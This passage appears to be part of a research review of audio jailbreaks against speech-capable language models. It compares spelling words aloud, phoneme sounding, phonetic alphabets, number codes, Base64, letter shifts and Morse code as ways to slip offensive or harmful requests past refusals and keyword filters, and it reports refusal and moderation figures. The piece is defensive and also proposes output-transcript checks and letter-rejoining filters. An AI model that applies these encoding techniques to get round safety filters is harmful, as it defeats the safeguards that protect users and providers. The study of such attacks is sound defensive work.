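Before hiding single words, the team gave models the complete sentence, first typed and then as a recording to repeat. The table shows the results for the two models that could do both, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio and Alibaba's Qwen-omni-turbo.

| Model and sentences | Typed: trials refused | Typed: sentences always refused | Spoken: trials refused | Spoken: sentences always refused |
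|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, Ethos | 87.0% | 80.1% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, custom | 71.1% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, Chinese | 36.1% | 6.3% | 58.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo, Ethos | 9.9% | 9.2% | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo, custom | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo, Chinese | 2.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Speaking the whole sentence made refusal more likely in every case but the last, where the model hardly refused at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems check the audio and block it when they detect something inappropriate. But all the sentences were abusive, so the test can't show whether the models were also more likely to refuse to repeat harmless recordings.

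Other tests comparing speech with text don't show that models are generally safer with either. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that 95% of GPT-4o's answers to typed safety tests were not unsafe, compared with 93% of its answers to spoken versions. According to *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Alibaba's Qwen2 tended to do the opposite.

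The two refusal measures together show how much repeated attempts help. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 36.1% of the trials with typed Chinese sentences, but it refused only 6.3% of the sentences all ten times. On Ethos, it refused about four in five sentences every time, and the figures imply that it refused the rest about 35% of the time.

### Spelling usually beat the other audio methods

The team planned to test five models but could test only GPT-4o-mini-audio and Qwen-omni-turbo with recorded words. GPT-4o-mini-tts and GPT-5 nano don't accept audio, and Gemini 2.5 Live couldn't interpret the task. For each model, the team kept only the sentences that the model had refused ten times out of ten when they were typed. Based on the refusal rates in the table, this left GPT-4o-mini-audio with at most about 331 Ethos sentences and 38 custom ones, and Qwen-omni-turbo with about 38 from Ethos. The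 comparison between the three audio methods therefore covers only two models and only English sentences.

Spelling usually worked best. When the offensive word was spelled out in the recording, GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 35.2% of trials on Ethos, though it had refused the same sentences every time they were typed. Choosing sentences that it had always refused explains a little of that drop, because a sentence that the model refuses 90% of the time has a 35% chance of being refused ten times in a row. But the model would still refuse such sentences about 90% of the time in a new test. Switching among the four output voices that the team tried made little difference.

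Recordings of the offensive word spoken normally also reduced refusals, so much of the effect again seems to come from splitting the request. The team didn't test typing the separate letters into the gap, which would have shown whether the letters had to be spoken. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, typed letters had worked much less well than spoken ones.

Two attacks that used only text generally did better than all three audio methods. One requested a sentence in pieces and joined the recordings. The other requested the words in a scrambled order and rearranged them afterwards. Chen and colleagues think the audio methods did worse because the models failed to recognize some of the recorded words. The exception was GPT-4o-mini-audio on Ethos, where spelling worked best. The model refused 75.5% of trials with scrambling alone and 13.6% with scrambling and spelling combined.

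### Phonemes were hardest to decode

Models had more trouble recognizing a word from its spoken phonemes than from its letters or its normal pronunciation. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the same phonemes can make up more than one word, and because the models were probably trained on few recordings of people sounding words out. Language models are more familiar with written phonemes. *Read to Hear* points out that they have been trained on text containing both notations and have learned which words they stand for.

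To help the models, the team typed a list of candidate words and told the models to choose from it. The attack still worked when the list contained only the right word.

These results are poor evidence about whether phonemes can disguise a word, because the candidate list puts the offensive word into the typed request in standard spelling, where a keyword filter can find it. If the list has only one candidate, the model can fill the gap without decoding the recording. The attack then shows that separating a word from its sentence can prevent a refusal, but not that phonemes can get the word past a filter.

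Newer models still make mistakes with individual speech sounds. For *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) had three trained speakers record 396 words each, with one sound per word deliberately wrong or missing, and asked models to write down the phonemes. The phoneme error rate was 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5 and 10.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If errors were independent, a model with a 9.3% error rate would get all seven sounds of "pineapple" right about half the time. Models particularly confused similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thin" and the "f" in "fin".

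Gemini 3.8 Flash also tended to write the normal pronunciation instead of the one in the recording, especially when it had more context. In synthetic recordings, it identified 72% of the errors in isolated words, 24% when the same words were in sentences, and 16% in longer passages. Shi and colleagues used whole spoken words, so their test differs from the HarmGen task, but the results suggest that even an audio-native model partly corrects unusual pronunciations towards familiar words, much as a speech recognizer does.

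A cascaded system would probably handle sounded-out phonemes badly, because its recognizer is built to transcribe words. When Google Assistant received nonsense syllables in the experiment by Bispham and colleagues, it turned them into unrelated real words. A recognizer given "p, eye, n, a, p, uh, l" might likewise write a few short words. The filter would then miss "pineapple", but the text model would be unlikely to recover it. None of these studies tested phonemes on a cascade.

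### Why Chinese words can't be spelled aloud

The team didn't use spelling on the Chinese sentences because Chinese characters have no letters to read out. Each character stands for a syllable and usually a meaning. Recording the word as it is normally spoken works in any language, and the team used that method for Chinese.

A speaker could instead spell a word in pinyin, which uses Latin letters. Without tone marks, 菠萝 ("pineapple") and 剥落 ("to peel off") are both spelled "boluo", so the model would have to use context to tell them apart. Pinyin therefore has the same weakness as phonemes in English, since it identifies a sound and not a written word. Chen and colleagues note that a Chinese version of their phoneme attack would need pinyin, and leave it for later work.

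Models may be able to use such input. In *Phun-Bench*, language models generally judged the similarity of Chinese sounds better when given pinyin instead of characters. Models that could hear the questions also improved clearly.

### Checking the text that comes with the speech

Many models that generate speech also produce the text of their answer at the same time. OpenAI's *Realtime*, a reference page for developers, specifies that audio output always comes with a transcript. If a model has joined spelled letters into a word and says that word, the transcript should contain it in standard spelling. A filter can check this text before the user receives the audio.

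Chen and colleagues tried this by running OpenAI's moderation service on GPT-4o-mini-audio's answers to the 62 custom sentences. The table shows how many attacks the service flagged and the average harm score it gave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Flagged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Word spelled aloud | 57.06% | 0.49 |
| Word spoken normally | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Word sounded out in phonemes | 82.39% | 0.71 |
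| Sentence requested in pieces | 84.54% | 0.73 |
| Words in scrambled order | 72.48% | 0.59 |
| Scrambled words, after restoring the order | 93.29% | 0.86 |

The last three rows cover the attacks that used only text. To catch a sentence requested in pieces, a provider has to store the text of a user's recent requests and check them together. To catch scrambled words, it has to try different orders.

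Spelling has the lowest figure, and the study doesn't explain why. Some of the missed sentences were probably harmless. Each custom sentence contains only one offensive word, so if the model joined the letters into a different word, there was nothing offensive for the filter to detect. The filter is also imperfect, since it missed about 7% of the restored sentences even though the model had received all their words as text.

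In other cases, the model may have said the word but written it differently, for example as separate letters. A second check supports this. The team transcribed the recordings with Whisper and sent the transcripts to the same moderation service, which flagged at least 66% of them for every attack. For spelled words, the average score was 0.64 for the transcripts and 0.49 for the model's own text. For the other attacks, the transcripts scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the model's text. If both checks used the same recordings, Whisper wrote some offensive words in a more recognizable form than the model had.

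Transcribing the finished audio was less reliable when someone had altered the file before publishing it. A provider can avoid this problem by checking the answer before releasing it.

Even in Whisper's transcripts, spelled words scored lower than words spoken normally (0.77) or sounded out (0.82). This suggests that GPT-4o-mini-audio more often said the wrong word when it had to join letters. The ranking of the attacks doesn't reflect this, because the team compared refusals first and used toxicity scores only to break ties. Spelling may therefore have been the best audio method for avoiding refusals but not for producing the intended sentence.

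### Where developers apply such checks

Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that OpenAI's models did not include this check. OpenAI had said in the *GPT-4o System Card* that it ran its moderation model on transcripts of spoken input and output. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI was mainly describing the ChatGPT app, where it blocked output in "certain high-severity categories", while developers build GPT-4o-mini-audio into their own products.

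Those developers can add the check themselves. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for programmers, describes output filters that read the transcript of the answer, by default after every 100 characters and again at the end. The model usually generates text faster than it can be spoken, so the filter can often stop the answer before the user hears the unsafe part. The guide also warns that a transcript of the user's speech is only a rough guide to how the model interpreted it, and may arrive after the model has started to respond. For a spelled word, it is therefore better to check the text of the answer than the transcript of the user's speech.

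A developer can also transcribe finished speech from any source. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combined Whisper with a text classifier trained on deliberately imperfect transcripts, which were made by converting text to speech and transcribing the result. It correctly classified content as safe or unsafe in 93.6% and 95.9% of cases on two parts of the paper's own benchmark. A second classifier checked the audio for things a transcript leaves out, such as a child's voice or gunfire. The benchmark focuses on voices, sounds and languages, so these figures don't show how well the system would handle a wrongly joined spelling.

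The HarmGen results also describe older models. OpenAI released a newer voice model to developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

### When the answer doesn't repeat the word

A word disguised in the prompt can appear undisguised in the model's answer. In HarmGen it usually has to, because the attacker wants listeners to hear the offensive word, and the attack fails if the model says the letters one by one.

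Most jailbreaks aim to get an answer, which need not contain the hidden word. If a user spells "pineapple" aloud and asks how to slice it, the model can reply, "Cut off the top and bottom, stand it upright and remove the skin in strips." The reply never names the fruit, so a keyword filter finds nothing. Checking the output then requires a classifier that can recognize the subject from the instructions, however the model would have spelled the word.

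## Phonetic alphabets, number codes, ciphers and Morse code

Callers routinely spell out names, email addresses and booking codes, and after a mishearing they often switch to a phonetic alphabet, which replaces each letter with a word that begins with it. In the NATO alphabet, which pilots and armed forces use, "pineapple" becomes "Papa India November Echo Alfa Papa Papa Lima Echo". A jailbreaker could use this method too, or try a code that is harder to say, such as numbers in place of letters, Base64 or Morse code.

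### Spelling in customer service

Automated phone agents depend on callers spelling out details. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on returns, flight changes and phone plans. They instructed the agents to have customers spell names, emails and IDs letter by letter, and to ask again if the details didn't match an account. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) instructed simulated callers to repeat a detail more slowly in the NATO alphabet if the agent misheard it.

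Their sample code ends with "J as in Jaguar", although the NATO word is Juliett. *Auto Review* (2025), a paper on extracting information from phone conversations, also gives examples of improvised spelling, such as "p as in paul n as in nancy", followed by plain letters, for the name Pnottric. In another example, a speaker gives the name Jasmine, but the spelling shows that it is Jasmin.

Voice agents still have trouble with spelled input. Bogavelli and colleagues ran 1,065 conversations with each of 12 systems and counted how often the agent fell silent until the call timed out. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 did this 15 times, but in 73% of those cases the caller had just spelled something or read out a code.

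### How recognizers write spelled letters

The English names of B, C, D, E, G, P, T and V rhyme, and most of them differ only by a short consonant. M and N are also easy to confuse. "Pineapple" has five letters from the rhyming group and an N. AWS's *Capturing slot values with spelling styles during the conversation*, a guide to Amazon's software for building phone bots, warns that a bot may transcribe the booking code "abp123" as "abb123".

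Even when a recognizer gets every letter right, it may output "P I N E", "P-I-N-E" or "pine". In Google Cloud's speech recognition service, a developer can influence the format by giving a hint about what kind of item to expect. The documentation shows "c q b c f" becoming "cqbcf" when the hint is for a sequence of letters, and "a one b two c three o" becoming "a1b2c3o" when the sequence may include digits. Without a hint, the format depends on the recognizer's training transcripts and formatting rules.

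The best measurements of accuracy come from *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 speech recognizers on 300 recordings of workplace dictation. The recordings contained 1,482 items that had to come out exactly right, including 97 sequences spelled letter by letter. GPT-5.5 judged whether each transcript contained enough information to recover the item. The recognizers succeeded on 92.1% of spelled sequences, acronyms and specialist terms combined, and on 87.3% of reference numbers, product codes and account numbers.

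These figures are probably higher than a phone service would get, because the speakers read carefully and the researchers replaced poor recordings. Baumgartner and colleagues also ignored differences in spacing and punctuation, so their results don't show how often recognizers join letters into a word, which a keyword filter depends on.

Word error rate is again a poor guide. The system with the lowest rate, 4.3%, ranked only twelfth for exact recovery of items.

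Some software decodes phonetic alphabets directly. AWS's *Introducing spelling support in Amazon Lex* (2021) announced two settings for phone bots. One joins spelled letters, so that "x i u l a n" becomes the name "xiulan". The other also decodes phrases such as "a as in apple", "a for apple" and "a like apple". These settings show that decoding is practical, but developers switch them on for a single question, such as the caller's last name, so they don't protect the rest of a conversation.

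### What a phonetic alphabet leaves in the transcript

When someone spells "pineapple" aloud in the NATO alphabet, a speech recognizer should write "Papa India November Echo Alpha Papa Papa Lima Echo". It may change the official spelling "Alfa" to "Alpha", but the initial stays the same. Standardizing the spelling leaves the message intact because the message depends on which words the speaker chose, not on how they are spelled. A keyword filter looking for "pineapple" will not find it in the transcript.

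Better speech recognition preserves these codes more reliably, so it doesn't help remove the jailbreaks that use them. People designed phonetic alphabets so that listeners would hear each letter correctly. *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet*, from 1996, describes how to choose words that listeners will not confuse when someone reads a sequence aloud over a phone line.

According to the same paper, the words of the NATO alphabet are familiar but uncommon. Several never occur in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, and all of them occur there fewer than 85 times. Nine of them in a row are therefore conspicuous, which is useful for detecting the alphabet.

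A speaker can avoid this by choosing other words. The initials of "Pretty interesting news, everyone: Anna played piano last evening" also spell "pineapple", and the sentence looks ordinary. But a chatbot has no reason to read the initials unless the speaker tells it to, and that instruction would appear in the transcript in plain words.

A filter could check the initials of every passage, though this works better for long words than short ones. If all letters were equally common as initials, a given nine-letter word would turn up by chance about once in 5.4 trillion positions, and a given three-letter word once in 17,576. With 100 three-letter words on its list, the filter would raise a false alarm about once every 176 words of text.

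### Rejoining the letters before filtering

Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, built a program that turns NATO words in a transcript back into letters. They wanted to measure how well people and software understand damaged police and fire radio, using synthetic recordings of New Jersey license plates. The program removes the opening sentence and common words such as "the". It then matches each remaining word to the most similar word in the NATO alphabet. One of its two measures of similarity is

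score = 1 − *d* / *m*,

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into the other and *m* is the length of the longer word. If the recognizer wrote "brave" instead of "bravo", *d* would be 1 and *m* would be 5, giving a score of 0.8, and the program would still read the letter B.

Matching of this kind can't make up for the damage in a badly degraded recording. The 29 human listeners were more accurate than the program in every condition when it used Google's recognizer, and in all but the mildest conditions when it used Whisper. But the recognizers date from about 2023, and most voice assistants get much cleaner sound.

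The program treats everything after the opening sentence as a license plate, so it would turn every word of an ordinary conversation into a letter. A filter would have to look for signs of spelling, such as several single letters in a row, a run of NATO words, or phrases like "P as in Paul". A single NATO word isn't enough, since the caller may be talking about someone named Oscar or Mike.

The filter could check both the original transcript and a rejoined copy, while the chatbot receives only the original. A mistake in rejoining would then cause at most a false alarm, and wouldn't corrupt a customer's booking code.

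The examples in *Auto Review* show what such a program would have to handle. In "d a r a for alpha", the speaker gives the first name Dar and then the surname initial A, but a program that simply joins letters would get "dara". In another example, the transcript has "C like Tango" and the right letter is T, so the code word is more reliable than the letter before it. According to *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet*, people reading sequences aloud tend to skip, repeat or swap words rather than misread them. The filter should therefore allow small differences, as it would for scrambled letters.

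Blocking all spelled input would be simpler but would break normal service. The agents in *τ-Voice* had to ask for spelling, and a caller whose surname the recognizer can't transcribe correctly may have no other way to give it.

### Numbers for letters

A simple number code replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet, so "cat" becomes 3, 1, 20. Anyone can say these numbers aloud, but inverse text normalization may change how they are written, so the recognizer could output "3 1 20", "31 20" or "3120". In Google Cloud's examples, "one two three" becomes "123", and a radio frequency spoken as "twelve twenty" becomes "1220".

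Recognizers differ a good deal in how they write numbers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) sorted the errors of nine recognizer configurations in English dictation. Numbers written in a different form from the reference transcript made up 14% to 31% of the wrong words, depending on the system.

Merging the digits removes the boundaries between letters, but the message may still be readable. "3120" can only mean "cat", because no letter has the number 0 or 31. The digits of "bad" (2, 1, 4) merge into "214", which could also mean "ud" or "bn". "Pineapple" becomes "16914511616125", which has 72 possible readings. Most are gibberish such as "afiadeaafafabe", so a chatbot that can use the code could probably pick out the English word.

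A program could also try all 72 readings and pass them to a filter, but it would find words that nobody intended, because phone calls are full of prices, dates and order numbers. For example, the house number 3120 can be read as "cat" (3, 1, 20). Number codes are therefore harder to filter than phonetic alphabets, at least for short words, though a filter could still detect an instruction to decode them.

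### Base64 and letter shifts

Base64 encodes text using capital letters, lowercase letters, digits and two symbols, with "G" and "g" as different characters. For example, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Reading this aloud as "a, g, v, s, b, g, eight, equals" loses the capitalization, and the six letters could be capitalized in 2⁶, or 64, ways.

In this example, only two of the 64 versions decode entirely into ordinary printable characters, "hello" and "heRlo", so a program could recover the word easily. A chatbot that decodes Base64 without running a program might find this harder, since it would also have to restore the capitals.

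The speaker could name each capital, as in "capital G", but this makes the message longer and gives the recognizer more chances to make a mistake. The recognizers tested by Baumgartner and colleagues recovered 69.1% of commands, file paths, variable names and similar strings, in which symbols and capitals often matter. Longer strings are more likely to contain an error. If a recognizer got each character right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight characters of "aGVsbG8=" right 92% of the time, but a 160-character string only 20% of the time. One wrong character in Base64 damages one or two characters of the decoded message, while a missing character shifts everything after it.

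The Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places, turns "pineapple" into "slqhdssoh", which nobody can pronounce, so a speaker has to spell it out. A few shifted words are pronounceable. The same cipher turns "hello" into "khoor", which a recognizer would probably transcribe as a real word such as "core". A shift of 13 turns "green" into "terra", which a recognizer might transcribe correctly.

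A message in shifted letters is easier to read after a recognition mistake than one in Base64. If the recognizer writes B instead of D in "slqhdssoh", the message decodes to the still readable "pineypple". But rejoining the letters doesn't help a keyword filter, because the joined string is still in code. The filter would have to try all 25 shifts, which takes a computer almost no time. Otherwise, it would have to flag the string as strange text with the characters-per-token test that Zychlinski and Kainan developed for typed prompts.

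### What these encodings did in text

Two studies from 2024 tested such codes as typed jailbreaks. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, collected 20 ways of transforming text, including Base64, Morse code and three letter-substitution ciphers, and combined them at random, so a request might go through two or three in a row. The prompt explained each step with a harmless example sentence. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to 320 requests from HarmBench.

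When Huang tried 25 random combinations of transformations per request, at least one produced a harmful answer for 83.8% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88.1% to GPT-4o and 91.2% to Claude 3 Opus. The attack depended on trying many combinations, because a single one had a low success rate, as did many of the individual transformations.

Huang required every transformation to be reversible. If *f* is the encoding and *s* is the original text, then *f*⁻¹(*f*(*s*)) = *s*. Pronunciation and transcription can also change the encoded text. If *r* represents those changes, the chatbot has to recover *s* from *r*(*f*(*s*)). NATO words mostly pass through *r* unchanged, but Base64 text loses its capitalization unless the speaker says which letters are capitals. A combination of three encodings fails if *r* damages any one of them badly enough.

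Li, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *StructuralSleight*, tested the number code on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. They always put the request inside a structured template, such as a table or a piece of program code, with blanks for the chatbot to fill in. Two harmless examples showed how to decode the numbers. The table compares success rates with and without the number code when the template was a Python class, a common structure in computer programs.

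| Model | Template with plain request | Template with number code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.08% | 34.23% |
| GPT-4o | 23.08% | 52.12% |
| Claude 2.0 | 17.50% | 3.85% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.73% | 46.92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.42% | 0.38% |

The code helped the attack most on Claude 3 Opus, which had refused nearly all the plain requests but could evidently read the numbers. It made the attack fail on Llama 3 70B. Llama probably misread the numbers, since it gave harmful answers to 66.35% of requests when the same template used reversed wording instead. GPT-4o scored the answers, and it agreed with human labels 87.5% of the time in a check on 520 answers from GPT-4.

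This attack would be hard to reproduce by voice because the template contains brackets, labels and line breaks that are tedious to read aloud. The results show that some chatbots in 2024 could decode a list of numbers and answer a request they would otherwise have refused, but not what would happen if someone spoke the numbers.

These models are also old, and the closest comparison with current ones is Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests on Claude. In those tests, more capable models coped better with the jailbreaks, but Anthropic's separate classifiers stopped most of them. A code that a chatbot can read is therefore no longer enough for a jailbreak to work if a classifier can read it too.

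### How long the codes take to say

Typing an encoded request takes seconds with a converter, but speaking it takes much longer. The recordings in *VoiceCodeBench* averaged 67 seconds and contained between 95 and 206 words, or roughly two words a second. The table applies this rate to a request of 20 words and 100 letters and counts each letter name, number word or code word as one word. The Morse figure assumes tones sent at 20 words a minute, a common speed for experienced operators.

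| How the speaker gives the request | Words to say | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 20 | 10 seconds |
| Letter by letter, plain or shifted | 100 | 50 seconds |
| NATO words | 100 | 50 seconds |
| Numbers for letters | about 108 | 54 seconds |
| "A as in apple" for each letter | 400 | 200 seconds |
| Base64, naming the capitals | about 227 | 113 seconds |
| Morse tones | none | 60 seconds |

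The number code needs a few extra words because the letters U to Z have two-word numbers, such as "twenty-one". The Base64 estimate assumes 160 characters, with the same proportion of capitals as the Base64 form of "pineapple". All the spoken codes would take longer in practice, since the estimates leave out pauses and word breaks, and many NATO words have two or three syllables.

Every coded version is too long for the audio-native models that accept only about 30 seconds of sound. A cascaded system can handle longer recordings. Janak and colleagues explain that Whisper transcribes them in consecutive 30-second pieces. In live conversation, pauses can also make an assistant reply too early, as GPT-4o did with long spoken jailbreaks.

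An attacker can save most of this time by encoding only one word. Spelling "pineapple" in letters or NATO words takes about five seconds, no longer than spelling an ordinary surname or booking code. Speaking time therefore protects against encoded sentences but hardly at all against a single encoded word. A developer could limit how many characters a caller may spell in one turn. A limit of 40, for instance, would allow nearly all names, email addresses and reference numbers, but not a coded sentence of 100 letters.

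### Morse code as sound

Morse code is the only one of these codes made for sound without words. Each letter is a pattern of short and long tones, with the long ones lasting three times as long. The recognizer in a cascaded system is trained to transcribe speech, not to decode beeps, so the message should normally be lost before it reaches the text model. An audio-native model might in principle detect the pattern.

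Hughes and colleagues tried Morse code on Google's Gemini 1.5 models in an appendix to their paper on Best-of-N jailbreaking. The models couldn't tell long tones from short ones, even after hearing examples, so the jailbreak couldn't be tested. This result reflects the models' inability to distinguish the tones rather than their safety training, and a model that can distinguish them might behave differently. The tests of newer audio models in earlier sections used speech, sometimes with background sound, but none used coded tones.

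A person could instead say the Morse symbols. "Dot dash" stands for A, and a recognizer can write it as words or as ".-", keeping the symbols either way. Formatting software already does something similar with computer commands, where "double dash dry dash run" should become "--dry-run", but the median recognizer tested by Baumgartner and colleagues recovered only 52.0% of commands.

Speech recognition is more likely to lose the gaps between Morse letters than the dots and dashes. "Dot dash" means A, but with a pause after the dot it means E followed by T, and a transcript may not record the pause. A speaker could say "next letter" between letters, but that would make the message even longer.

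### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have measured phonetic alphabets or spoken ciphers as jailbreaks. The closest results are for words spelled aloud to Gemini 1.5 Pro and words sounded out to GPT-4o-mini-audio. Both tests used audio-native models, with the rest of the request typed.

Researchers could easily test a cascade directly with harmless and harmful requests that differ in only one word. They could give the text model that word in standard spelling, as typed NATO words, and as a transcript of someone saying the NATO words. Comparing the last two would show how much of the disguise speech recognition removes, which is likely to be very little for a phonetic alphabet. Running the transcripts through a filter before and after a short program rejoins the letters would show how much of the remaining problem that program can fix.
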